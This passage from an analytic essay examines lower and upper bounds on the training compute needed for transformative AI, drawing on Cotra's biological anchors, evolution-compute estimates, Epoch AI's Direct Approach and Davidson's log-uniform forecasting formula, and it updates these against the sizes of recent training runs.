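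Cotra has two further reasons for expecting a requirement well above 10^24. The first is that larger networks also need more data, so the tenfold allowance over the brain in her neural network hypotheses raises training compute about a hundredfold. The second is an analogy with technology in general. Training is more like making a brain than running one, and in a brief comparison, the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that human inventions typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make as their natural counterparts, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much to run.

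For these reasons, Cotra centred her lifetime hypothesis at 10^27 FLOP, three orders of magnitude above lifetime compute, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. The distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail towards higher values.

She then adjusted the distribution because transformative AI did not yet exist in 2020. She reasoned that if 10^25 FLOP were enough, some company would probably have paid for it already. She removed all the probability below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what AlphaStar had used, a steadily smaller share between 10^23 and 10^27, and none above that. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and moved its median to about 10^28. She gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%, partly because it implied that investors were badly mispricing AI companies and that economic growth might jump tenfold without passing through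 intermediate rates.

This doesn't justify using 10^27 or 10^28 as the lower bound, because both figures are medians. Even after all her upward adjustments, Cotra left half of the hypothesis's probability below them. Her reasoning does suggest that a log-uniform prior starting at 10^24 puts rather a lot of probability on low requirements. That prior gives the four orders of magnitude up to 10^28 a total of 24%, while the hypothesis contributes only 2.5% below 10^28, half of the 5% Cotra assigns it. The lower tail of her short-horizon hypothesis adds some probability, but probably not enough to reach 24%.

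### Why one lifetime may be more than enough

Evolution worked under constraints that engineers do not face. Carlsmith lists limits on the brain's volume, energy use and growth, on the size of the genome, and on the speed and reliability of neurons. Evolution also cannot scrap a design and start again. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another, so a system might match the brain's abilities without imitating every signal. Any of these factors could bring the computation needed below 10^13 FLOP/s, and lifetime compute below 10^22 FLOP.

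Shulman adds that people get too little training for the size of their brains. A small animal with a 50% chance of dying every three months would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving a 30-month childhood. Evolution therefore keeps childhoods short even where more learning would help. An AI developer doesn't face this risk, and training for ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much. Shulman applies the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers worked out for dividing compute between a network's size and its training data. By that rule, a network the size of a human brain should get many millions of years of education. A smaller network trained for much longer could therefore reach the same ability with less total compute if it learned as efficiently as a brain, though Shulman acknowledges that present networks don't.

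Not all biological constraints suggest a lower requirement, though. Kokotajlo argues that evolution made brains intricate and quick to learn because a bigger brain or a longer childhood would have had serious drawbacks. A brain ten times larger needs ten times the energy and has to fit through the birth canal, whereas evolution could develop clever built-in structure over millions of generations with almost no such drawbacks. The brain would therefore be just as intricate even if a simple network ten times its size, with ten times the training, would do equally well. Such a network would need about 100 lifetimes of computation, or 10^26 FLOP. His argument makes a requirement not far above lifetime compute more plausible, but is no reason to expect one below it.

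Cotra describes two ways the requirement could be close to lifetime compute. A model running on only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP/s might be enough if it could learn from feedback every few seconds. Or researchers might find a way for a large model to learn from far less data than current trends imply. She thought both were unlikely within a few years of 2020, the first because it would require a design much more efficient than the brain.

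Progress in algorithms makes either route more likely over time. It also makes the bound ambiguous, because a compute requirement depends on the algorithms available in a given year, while human lifetime compute does not. Suppose a forecaster takes 10^24 FLOP as the minimum with 2020 methods. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, as Cotra expected, the minimum with 2026 methods is 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A forecaster who keeps the bound at 10^24 in every year is making the stronger claim that no algorithm will ever learn more efficiently than a human.

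For the methods of the early 2020s, the argument that one lifetime is too little seems stronger, because it is based on measurements of how much data real networks used, while the argument for a lower requirement is mostly about what better designs might achieve. A minimum of 10^24 looks cautious for those methods but is much less secure as a permanent bound.

### Starting from the largest run so far

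Kokotajlo avoided most of these questions in 2021 by spreading his probability evenly from the largest training runs of the time up to evolution compute. Smaller runs had already failed to produce transformative AI. He also thought it reasonable to leave no gap above the largest runs, because they had just about reached lifetime compute, which he considered a relevant milestone.

Kokotajlo's evidence for the milestone comes from aviation. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things birds did that nobody understood, such as soaring long distances without flapping. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. The remaining mysteries of bird flight did not delay it for long. By analogy, AI might arrive soon after developers can match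 the size of a brain and the length of its training. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence, which is fair because it is a single case. He would like to know whether other inventions with a counterpart in nature followed the same pattern.

Training runs have since gone well past lifetime compute. AlphaStar had used about 100 times brain debugging compute by 2019. The largest runs passed 10^24 FLOP, the central estimate of lifetime compute, some time between GPT-3 in 2020 and Gemini Ultra in 2023. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 500 human lifetimes on that estimate, or five if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s. The largest runs still fall short of lifetime compute only if the brain performs more than about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Models trained with far less compute than Grok 4 have also passed the central estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, is 3.8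 × 10^24 FLOP, according to figures that Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, repeated in a forum discussion.

Training runs are now near even the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis. At the rate of algorithmic progress she expected, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2026 methods is equivalent to one of 2 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above her original median of 10^27 and below the adjusted 10^28. The real equivalent may be higher. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data and found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute.

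None of this refutes a lower bound of 10^24 FLOP, because only a transformative system trained with less compute could do that. A log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^41 puts 18% of its probability on the first three orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who held it gave an 82% chance that the frontier would reach 10^27 without transformative AI. With Davidson's starting point of 10^21, that chance is 70%. The outcome therefore favours the higher starting point by a factor of only 1.2.

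The forecaster should now remove the orders of magnitude that did not work and share their probability among the rest. Whether the prior started at 10^21 or 10^24, fourteen orders of magnitude remain, from 10^27 to 10^41, and each gets 7.1%. Kokotajlo's method gives the same result directly, which is why the choice among bounds that the frontier has already passed now makes little difference to the forecast. (It makes some if the forecaster also sets aside belief for requirements above the upper bound.)

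Kokotajlo's shortcut assumes that every run up to the frontier was a fair test of whether its compute was enough. But a developer can have enough compute and still choose the wrong design or data, and a new system's effect on the economy takes time to appear. Cotra's gradual adjustment handles this better. Suppose a forecaster who started at 10^24 rules out everything below 10^25 FLOP, leaves everything above 10^27 unchanged, and discounts the range between them on a sliding scale. That range then keeps about 7% of the probability, which is the forecaster's chance that the largest runs already have enough compute for transformative AI. A prior that starts at the frontier sets that chance to zero.

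## Choosing the upper bound: the computation done by evolution

The usual upper bound is the computation done by evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. Natural selection did so by keeping random changes that led to more offspring, without aiming at intelligence. In the interview with Patel, Shulman called this "something of an upper bound", because brute force was enough. A developer with as much computation and a search method at least as good should also be able to produce general intelligence.

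Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguish a loose and a literal version of this argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). In the loose version, evolution's success shows that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find, so clever engineers will probably find it. The upper bound depends on the literal version, in which a fast enough computer runs an evolutionary algorithm, varying and selecting programs as evolution varied and selected animals, and gets a similar result. If such a run would work, the compute requirement can't be higher than the compute the run would use, even if nobody plans to do it.

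Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that the argument assumes that human-level intelligence is roughly what transformative AI needs, that FLOP are a sensible measure of what brains do, and that the activity of nervous systems accounts for what it took to evolve a human. The last assumption is probably the easiest to doubt.

### From worms to 10^41 FLOP

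Evolution compute is the computation that all nervous systems performed per second, multiplied by how long animals have had neurons. Cotra counts from about 600 million years ago, when animals split off from other complex life, because nearly all animals have neurons. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

For the computation per second she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm. With 10^21 worms,

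10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

A human brain performs about 10^11 times as much computation as a worm's nervous system, and the brains of today's seven billion people together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25. But people have been numerous only very recently. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the population before agriculture was under ten million, whose brains would have performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode.

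Her sum leaves out other small animals, and insects may perform more computation than worms. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10^19 living insects, most of which may have only a few thousand neurons. If each insect neuron performs as much computation as a human neuron (10^15 FLOP/s divided by 10^11 neurons, or 10^4 FLOP/s), an insect with 3,000 neurons performs 3 × 10^7 FLOP/s. All insects together then perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP/s, thirty times as much as the worms. Shulman and Bostrom use a deliberately high figure of 10^5 neurons per insect, the number in a fruit fly. That raises the total to 10^28 FLOP/s and evolution compute to about 10^44 FLOP. Cotra says she did not investigate her inputs very thoroughly, and by her method, 10^41 FLOP could easily be one to three orders of magnitude too low.

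The level of detail in the neuron model matters even more. Shulman and Bostrom count 10^25 neurons in all animals and consider models that use from about 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. They conclude that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. (The low end looks like a mistake, because 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each would perform 3 × 10^41 FLOP in a billion years.) The high end assumes a detailed electrical model of every neuron, which is far more than Carlsmith thinks is needed to match what a brain can do.

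### An estimate from sunlight

In a two-month, part-time project, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation done by evolution from energy instead. They started from a calculation by Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, who treated the whole Earth as a computer running on sunlight. He estimated that the Earth has about 4 × 10^24 joules available each year. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin, the Earth's yearly energy would be enough for about 10^47 erasures.

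Erdil then reduced this by eleven orders of magnitude. Each FLOP done by evolution probably requires 100 to 1,000 erasures, and real systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times the minimum energy. He took off another factor of 100 to 1,000 because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and a further factor of 100 because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin rather than 3. This left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

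Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that people use per FLOP. One version divides the energy in a person's food by the brain's computation, and another counts only the energy the brain uses. They reason that people get more computation from each joule than the average joule of sunlight produces, since about half of sunlight never reaches the ground. The result should therefore still be too high, so it can serve as an upper bound.

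| Energy per FLOP taken from | Lowest (FLOP) | Best guess (FLOP) | Highest (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit | 6 × 10^35 | 6 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^46 |
| Human body | 2 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^40 |
| Human brain | 2 × 10^36 | 9 × 10^37 | 6 × 10^40 |

They suggest 2 × 10^40 as a replacement for Cotra's 10^41. It is hard to derive their figure from the method they describe, so its closeness to Cotra's is not clearly independent confirmation. A person runs on about 100 watts, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 10^-13 joules per FLOP, counting the whole body's energy. At that rate, the energy the Earth receives in one year would support 4 × 10^37 FLOP, and a billion years of it would support 4 × 10^46. That is six orders of magnitude above their highest figure for the human body. Either their spreadsheet discounts all but about a millionth of the energy, or it contains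 a mistake. A discount of that size would not be absurd, because plants capture little of the sunlight and nervous systems use little of what plants capture. But then the answer depends mostly on the discount, which nobody knows well, and hardly at all on the energy budget, which made the approach attractive.

Ahuja and Schmidt's figures are not a good reason to lower the bound. They call the conversion from energy to FLOP unintuitive and possibly "fundamentally flawed", and note that estimates for the human brain alone span more than nine orders of magnitude. They also warn that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget might not be enough to simulate the Earth.

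### The world around the animals

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only the computation done by neurons, when a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the environment they respond to. Training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, similarly requires keeping track of the board as well as running the network. Sempere thinks the error could be many orders of magnitude but does not know how many.

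His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to simulations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running such hardware for a billion years would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, at most four trillionths of 10^41. This is not very reassuring, because a single Minecraft world could not hold 10^21 worms.

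A fairer test is to give the simulated environment as much compute as the neurons, which would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so 10^25 FLOP/s allows 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre. That is enough to run a separate Minecraft world for every patch five metres square. But if every worm needed its own Minecraft world, the environment would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much detail each animal has to experience, and nobody has a good way to find out. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up after spending about 15 hours looking for the coarsest environment that could still produce intelligence.

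At the extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10^60 FLOP. The blogger assumed 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment, and assigned one FLOP per atom per second for 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt consider the factor of a million arbitrary and one FLOP per atom much too low.

Cotra leaves the environment out because she expects simulating it to take little computation. A model that learns from text hardly needs an environment, and programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games do. Shulman and Bostrom likewise think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better for evolving intelligence than a copy of nature, and take less computation.

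Both replies are persuasive about what developers will actually need, but they do less to defend the upper bound. The bound is convincing because it is based on repeating a process that worked. If evolution is rerun in a world that takes less compute to simulate than the real one, we have no example of it succeeding, and the bound becomes another estimate of what ought to be enough.

### Whether Earth was lucky

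Every civilisation that looks into its own origins will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. They compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10^1000 does. Observers in both universes would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet. If Earth was the one success among a million similar planets, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail, and a developer might need about a million reruns, or 10^47 FLOP.

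How worrying this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether ten or a thousand people exist. Someone who knows only that they are one of these people should think a thousand is a hundred times as likely as ten. By the same rule, easy evolution becomes 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, and the worry disappears. Shulman and Bostrom admit that this is a lot to conclude from almost no evidence. Under the same assumption, anyone who starts with any probability that there are infinitely many observers like them should become certain of it.

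Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group, such as all intelligent beings. Before the people in the example learn anything else, the odds on the coin stay even, and humans' existence is no evidence of how hard they were to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that the selection effect could not have produced, such as abilities that evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. The same is true of crows and elephants, whose lines separated from the human one about 300 million and 100 million years ago, so getting from a worm's nervous system to an animal that uses tools was evidently not a fluke.

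That leaves room for luck before and after. Shulman allows in a set of slides that there may be a hard step between a crow or an octopus and a human, or that the common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. He played down both possibilities in the interview with Patel. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found, by counting neurons in many species, that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, which suggests that more neurons and a longer childhood explain much of the difference. If the lucky step was the first cell or the first brain, developers can skip it because they already have computers. This argument is convincing for cells but less so for brains, because early neurons may have had some subtle feature that current models of neurons lack, as Shulman and Bostrom conceded in 2012.

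Erdil estimated the size of the correction, which Ahuja and Schmidt report as at most six orders of magnitude. He used the economist Robin Hanson's model of how rarely civilisations arise, and accounted for one long search achieving more than many short ones with the same total computation. Erdil thinks no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared in the last ten million years. The selection effect is a reason to keep some probability above 10^41, but it depends on so many other assumptions that it hardly justifies a particular higher bound.

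### Why developers should need less than evolution

Shulman expects the ceiling to be well below the computation needed to repeat evolution, because developers can avoid much of the waste. They can select for intelligence the whole time, whereas evolution also selected for resisting disease, surviving famines and growing muscles. They don't have to try the same fatal mutation a billion times. They can also use gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which calculates the direction in which a small change to each parameter would improve the result. Natural selection depends only on which animals leave more offspring. Animals pass on only a small amount of DNA, and everything their brains have learned is lost when they die.

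A designed search could also save computation in other ways. Cotra notes that the size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would use. Luck also strongly influenced which animals survived, and a designed test could measure ability more reliably.

Nobody knows how much less computation than evolution we would need. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Experience since then rules out some of the larger savings, at least for present methods. Saving 15 orders of magnitude on evolution's 10^41 FLOP would put the requirement at 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about five times that much without being transformative.

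But present systems do support a lower ceiling in another way. AlphaStar's training took less computation than all the nervous systems on Earth perform in a second, by Cotra's estimate, and Grok 4's took about 50 seconds' worth. If developers searched no more efficiently than evolution, these systems would be only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra takes their greater capability as evidence that 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough to train transformative AI. She also argues that even experts have little basis for being confident that a training run so much larger than any in history would fail.

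Cotra still centred her evolution hypothesis at 10^41, though she gave it a long tail towards lower values. She had also left out some computation, such as simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons, and she assumed that the omissions roughly offset each other, which she calls a fudge. This seems sensible for an upper bound, which should be a figure the requirement is unlikely to exceed rather than a best guess. Cotra gave a 10% chance that the requirement is higher still and thought 25% defensible. A log-uniform prior has to reserve that probability for values outside its flat range.

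### A ceiling from scaling laws

Biological estimates are hard to test because they give predictions only for human-level AI, not for anything earlier. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) instead derives an upper bound from the measured performance of language models. Epoch AI calls this the Direct Approach and has built a forecast on it.

The method starts from the idea behind Turing's imitation game. If expert judges cannot tell a model's work from that of human experts, the model must be at least as competent as those human experts. The reverse does not hold, since a Go program can beat everyone with moves that no human would play. Imitating people well enough is therefore sufficient for competence but may not be necessary, so the compute it requires is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

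Barnett and Besiroglu measure how well a model imitates people by k, the average amount of output a judge has to see to tell reliably whether a model or a person produced it. If a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves to tell a chess program from a person, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because few games last that long. For text, k is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

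A language model's loss connects k to compute. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of human writing, and no model can remove it. The rest is the gap between the model and human writers, and this gap is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives to an ideal judge. A judge who starts from even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs evidence of about ln 9, or 2.2. Human judges notice only part of the evidence, so they need more text by some slowdown factor s. Roughly, then,

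k = 2.2 s / gap.

The scaling law behind the Chinchilla rule predicts that the gap shrinks as about C^-0.15, where C is training compute, when developers divide compute optimally between model size and data. Making the gap ten times smaller takes about 10^6.5 times as much compute.

To choose k, Epoch AI asked its staff how long a text would have to be, with the typical scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens as a reference point. It settled on an 80% confidence range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a geometric midpoint of about 21,000. The staff's median for the slowdown factor was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290. With these middle values, the gap can be at most 2.2 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0055. By the same scaling law, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a gap of about 0.15. Reducing it to 0.0055 takes a little over nine more orders of magnitude of compute, so the central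 value of the bound is between 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP.

This estimate is much less precise than it looks. A tenfold change in either k or the slowdown factor changes the estimate by 6.5 orders of magnitude, and both numbers come from a poll of one organisation's staff. Given the spread the staff gave for them, roughly a sixth of the probability lies above 10^41 FLOP, and some lies below 10^25 FLOP, which developers had already reached by 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu gradually reduce the probability of the low values, much as Cotra did.

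Epoch AI also adjusts the whole distribution downwards, because there may be ways to automate good reasoning that take less compute than imitating people. It expects the bound to be at most a few orders of magnitude too high if next-token predictors remain the dominant kind of model. It therefore multiplies every distance from 10^25 FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. The central value drops to about 10^32, and only about 3% of the probability lies above 10^41.

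The Direct Approach also makes strong assumptions. It needs the scaling law to hold for about ten orders of magnitude beyond the models DeepMind fitted it to, and for scientific writing as well as internet text. Under the same law, the central estimate requires about 2 × 10^18 tokens of training data, several million times as much as GPT-3 had. A model might also learn to write convincing papers without being able to do the research behind them, in which case the estimate would not be an upper bound.

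An advantage of Barnett and Besiroglu's method is that researchers can check parts of it. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure whether a person wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with an ideal judge would measure the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and see whether its bounds fit the compute those games actually took.

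Until someone does, the Direct Approach is not a good reason to replace 10^41 with 10^35. Its central value is the middle of a very wide distribution, so using it as the upper bound would leave out about half of the probability, or about a third after Epoch AI's adjustment. Under the Direct Approach, the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^41 is between 3% and about 17%, which is in line with Cotra's 10%.

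## Turning the prior into a forecast

After choosing the bounds, a forecaster needs three more numbers: the compute used in the largest training run so far, the compute the largest run will use by a given date, and the probability that the requirement is above the upper bound or that no amount of compute would be enough. The calculation can be done by hand, and most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

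### Davidson's calculation

Davidson estimates the chance of AGI by 2036 using a log-uniform prior from brain debugging compute, 10^21 FLOP, to evolution compute, 10^41 FLOP. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of the report gives the arithmetic. The bounds are 20 orders of magnitude apart, so each order of magnitude initially gets 5% of the probability. Reserving 20% for the possibility that AGI requires more than evolution compute reduces this to 4%.

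GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, had already covered about 2.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude without producing AGI. Those held 2.7 × 4% = 10.8% of the probability, and ruling them out leaves 89.2%. Dividing by 0.892 brings the total back to 100% and raises each remaining order of magnitude from 4% to about 4.5%. (Elsewhere Davidson puts GPT-3 at about 300 times the lower bound, which is 2.5 orders of magnitude rather than 2.7. The difference hardly affects the result.)

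GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that a dollar would buy 100 times as much compute by 2036, and he considered two budgets for the largest run. A budget of $100 million is about 20 times GPT-3's, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, so with cheaper compute the frontier grows by 3.3. A budget of $100 billion adds three more:

3.3 × 4.5% = 15%

6.3 × 4.5% = 28%

The report's main text has 29% for the larger budget, which looks like a rounding difference. Davidson gave the two budgets equal weight and got 22%, the highest figure from any of his compute models.

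He called $100 million conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The figure turned out to be very conservative. A run with that budget in 2036 would have used about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took nearly that much in 2025.

### The general formula

L and U are the lower and upper bounds and z is the frontier, all written as exponents of ten, so 10^27 FLOP is 27. k is the number of orders of magnitude by which the frontier will grow, and r is the reserved probability.

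Before anyone has trained anything, each order of magnitude between the bounds has a probability of (1 − r)/(U − L). The runs so far have ruled out z − L of them, which leaves a total probability of

1 − (1 − r)(z − L)/(U − L) = [(U − z) + r(z − L)] / (U − L).

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the updated probability of one order of magnitude. Multiplying by k gives the chance that the next k orders of magnitude include the requirement:

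P = (1 − r)k / [(U − z) + r(z − L)].

This formula holds as long as the frontier stays below the upper bound. If no probability is reserved for requirements above that bound, it reduces to k/(U − z), the share of the remaining distance to the bound that training runs will cover. The extra term r(z − L) appears because each failure also raises the probability that the requirement lies above the bound.

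Davidson's numbers are L = 21, U = 41, z = 23.7 and r = 0.2. The denominator is 17.3 + 0.2 × 2.7 = 17.84. P is therefore 0.8 × 3.3/17.84 = 14.8% for the smaller budget and 0.8 × 6.3/17.84 = 28.3% for the larger, as before.

That forecast has since fallen from 28% to 16%, because training runs have covered half the distance to Davidson's larger budget without producing AGI. With the frontier now at 10^27, the formula's denominator is 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 15.2. Davidson's larger budget would take the frontier to about 10^30, three orders of magnitude further, so the chance of AGI by then is 0.8 × 3/15.2 = 16%.

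If the prior runs from 10^24 to 10^41, the frontier is at 10^27, and compute grows by another three orders of magnitude, P is 16% with Davidson's 20% reserve and 21% with no reserve.

Because P is proportional to k, a forecaster who is unsure about future growth can use average growth. Davidson's two budgets average 4.8 orders of magnitude, which gives 21.5%. This works only if growth does not depend on the requirement, but it probably does. Davidson thought $100 billion plausible only if earlier investments had shown promising and profitable results. If investors spend more when AI is close to working, fast growth is more likely where the requirement is low, and using the average understates the chance of success.

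### Why the chance per order of magnitude rises

In Davidson's example, failure raised the probability of each remaining order of magnitude from 4% to 4.5%. This probability keeps rising with each further failure, up to the upper bound. The table uses the range from 10^24 to 10^41.

| Frontier (FLOP) | Chance that the next order of magnitude is enough, nothing reserved | The same, 20% reserved | Chance that the requirement is below 10^41 at all, 20% reserved |
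|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 80% |
| 10^27 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 77% |
| 10^30 | 9.1% | 6.6% | 72% |
| 10^35 | 17% | 9.8% | 59% |
| 10^40 | 100% | 19% | 19% |

A forecaster should grow more hopeful about the next step after every disappointment. Suppose someone is 80% sure that their keys are in a cabinet with seventeen drawers, and thinks each drawer is equally likely to hold them. Each empty drawer raises the chance that the keys are in the next one, because fewer drawers are left, but it also raises the chance that they are somewhere else. When only the last drawer remains, the chance that the keys are in the cabinet has fallen to 19%, which is still about four times the chance that the first drawer had at the start.

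Under a log-uniform prior, each failure makes success at the next order of magnitude of compute more likely. This reasoning is sound if the prior's upper limit is correct, but Davidson is wary of it otherwise. If 500 years of sustained effort had failed to produce AGI, he argues, it would be unreasonable to become more confident each year that the next year would succeed. In his main models, the chance of success per step falls with each failure, since failure suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. He makes an exception for the log-uniform prior because it has an end point, a level of compute by which success is very likely. Without a good reason for the end point, he warns, "your per-trial probability will be arbitrary", and it will also drop abruptly once the largest training runs reach that level.

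So the rise is as reasonable as the argument that as much compute as evolution used would be enough. A forecaster who chose 10^41 as the upper bound mainly so that the probabilities would sum to one has no good reason to become more hopeful as the frontier approaches it. One alternative is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper bound. Cotton-Barratt shows that under this distribution, the chance of success from one more unit of resources is a constant divided by the amount already used, so each further order of magnitude has the same chance of success however many have failed.

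Choosing a Pareto distribution over the log-uniform prior makes little difference to forecasts for the next few years. A Pareto distribution that matches the log-uniform prior at 10^27 FLOP, with 20% reserved, gives a 15% chance that the next three orders of magnitude will be enough, while the log-uniform prior gives 16%. The forecasts diverge only over longer ranges, and for all fourteen remaining orders of magnitude, the Pareto distribution gives 54% and the log-uniform prior 77%.

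### Shulman's rate argument

A probability per order of magnitude becomes a probability per year once the forecaster knows how fast the frontier is moving:

chance per year ≈ chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year.

Shulman used this in the interview with Patel to argue that AI is unusually likely to arrive during the present scale-up. He cited Epoch AI's data on training compute since 1952, which cover more than 20 orders of magnitude, perhaps 24. A little over half of that growth happened over nearly six decades, up to 2010. For most of that time, researchers spent similar amounts on each experiment and relied on chips getting cheaper. The rest came in the next thirteen years, about four times as fast, as budgets rose too.

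At a frontier of 10^27 FLOP, with 20% reserved, the next order of magnitude has a 5.5% chance of being enough. If budgets stayed constant and FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as Cotra expected, the frontier would move 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and the annual chance of success would be about 0.7%. If the frontier grew fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, the annual chance would be 3.8%.

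The argument also implies that the chance per year will drop when the scale-up ends. Suppose fivefold annual growth continues for five more years, after which budgets stop rising and training compute grows only because chips get cheaper. The five fast years cover 3.5 orders of magnitude and have a 19% chance of producing transformative AI. The next twenty years cover 2.4 orders of magnitude and add only 13 percentage points. A forecaster can therefore think that transformative AI is quite likely to come soon, but that it may take a long time if it doesn't.

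Shulman went further and suggested that the scale-up would cover about half of the remaining distance in roughly ten years. Under a uniform prior, that puts about half the probability on those ten years, conditional on AI being possible at all, which he thought likely. His estimate of the distance covered is optimistic if the ceiling is 10^41 FLOP and only physical compute counts. The frontier was at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so half the distance was 7.6 orders of magnitude. Fivefold annual growth would cover 7.0 of them in a decade, but spending would reach the limits of the economy well before then. His estimate is more plausible if it includes algorithmic progress or uses the lower ceiling he favours.

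The rate argument works for any prior that puts a fair amount of probability on the orders of magnitude just ahead, even if the prior isn't perfectly flat. Under such a prior, transformative AI is more likely to arrive in years when the compute used in training runs grows quickly. The argument also depends on measuring that growth rate correctly.

### Physical or effective compute

A forecaster can run the calculation in physical compute, which is what a developer can buy, or in effective compute, as Epoch AI does in its Direct Approach forecast.

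Counting algorithmic progress since 2020 puts the frontier closer to the upper bound and makes the frontier advance faster from now on.

Davidson's calculation uses only physical compute, and he modeled research effort separately. A forecast in physical compute assumes that the requirement stays constant while methods improve. This could be right if the bounds are fixed facts about how much computation it takes to produce a mind, but it fits poorly with the reason for the upper bound, which is that developers should need less computation than evolution once they have better methods.

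Forecasters can also keep the frontier in physical FLOP and lower the requirement over time, as Cotra did. In her model, the median of the evolution hypothesis falls from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^36 by 2100. Both approaches give the same answer because the formula depends only on the distances between the frontier and the bounds.

### How fast effective compute has grown

In a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's and Davidson's expectations with what happened. They had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it grew about 10.7 times a year. (The observed growth of physical compute alone was also 3.6 times a year.) The observed figures are the Epoch AI estimates in Crox's review of a later model by Davidson.

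| Yearly multiple | Expected | Observed | Observed, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 1.03 |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3. On these figures, about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, was in algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer.

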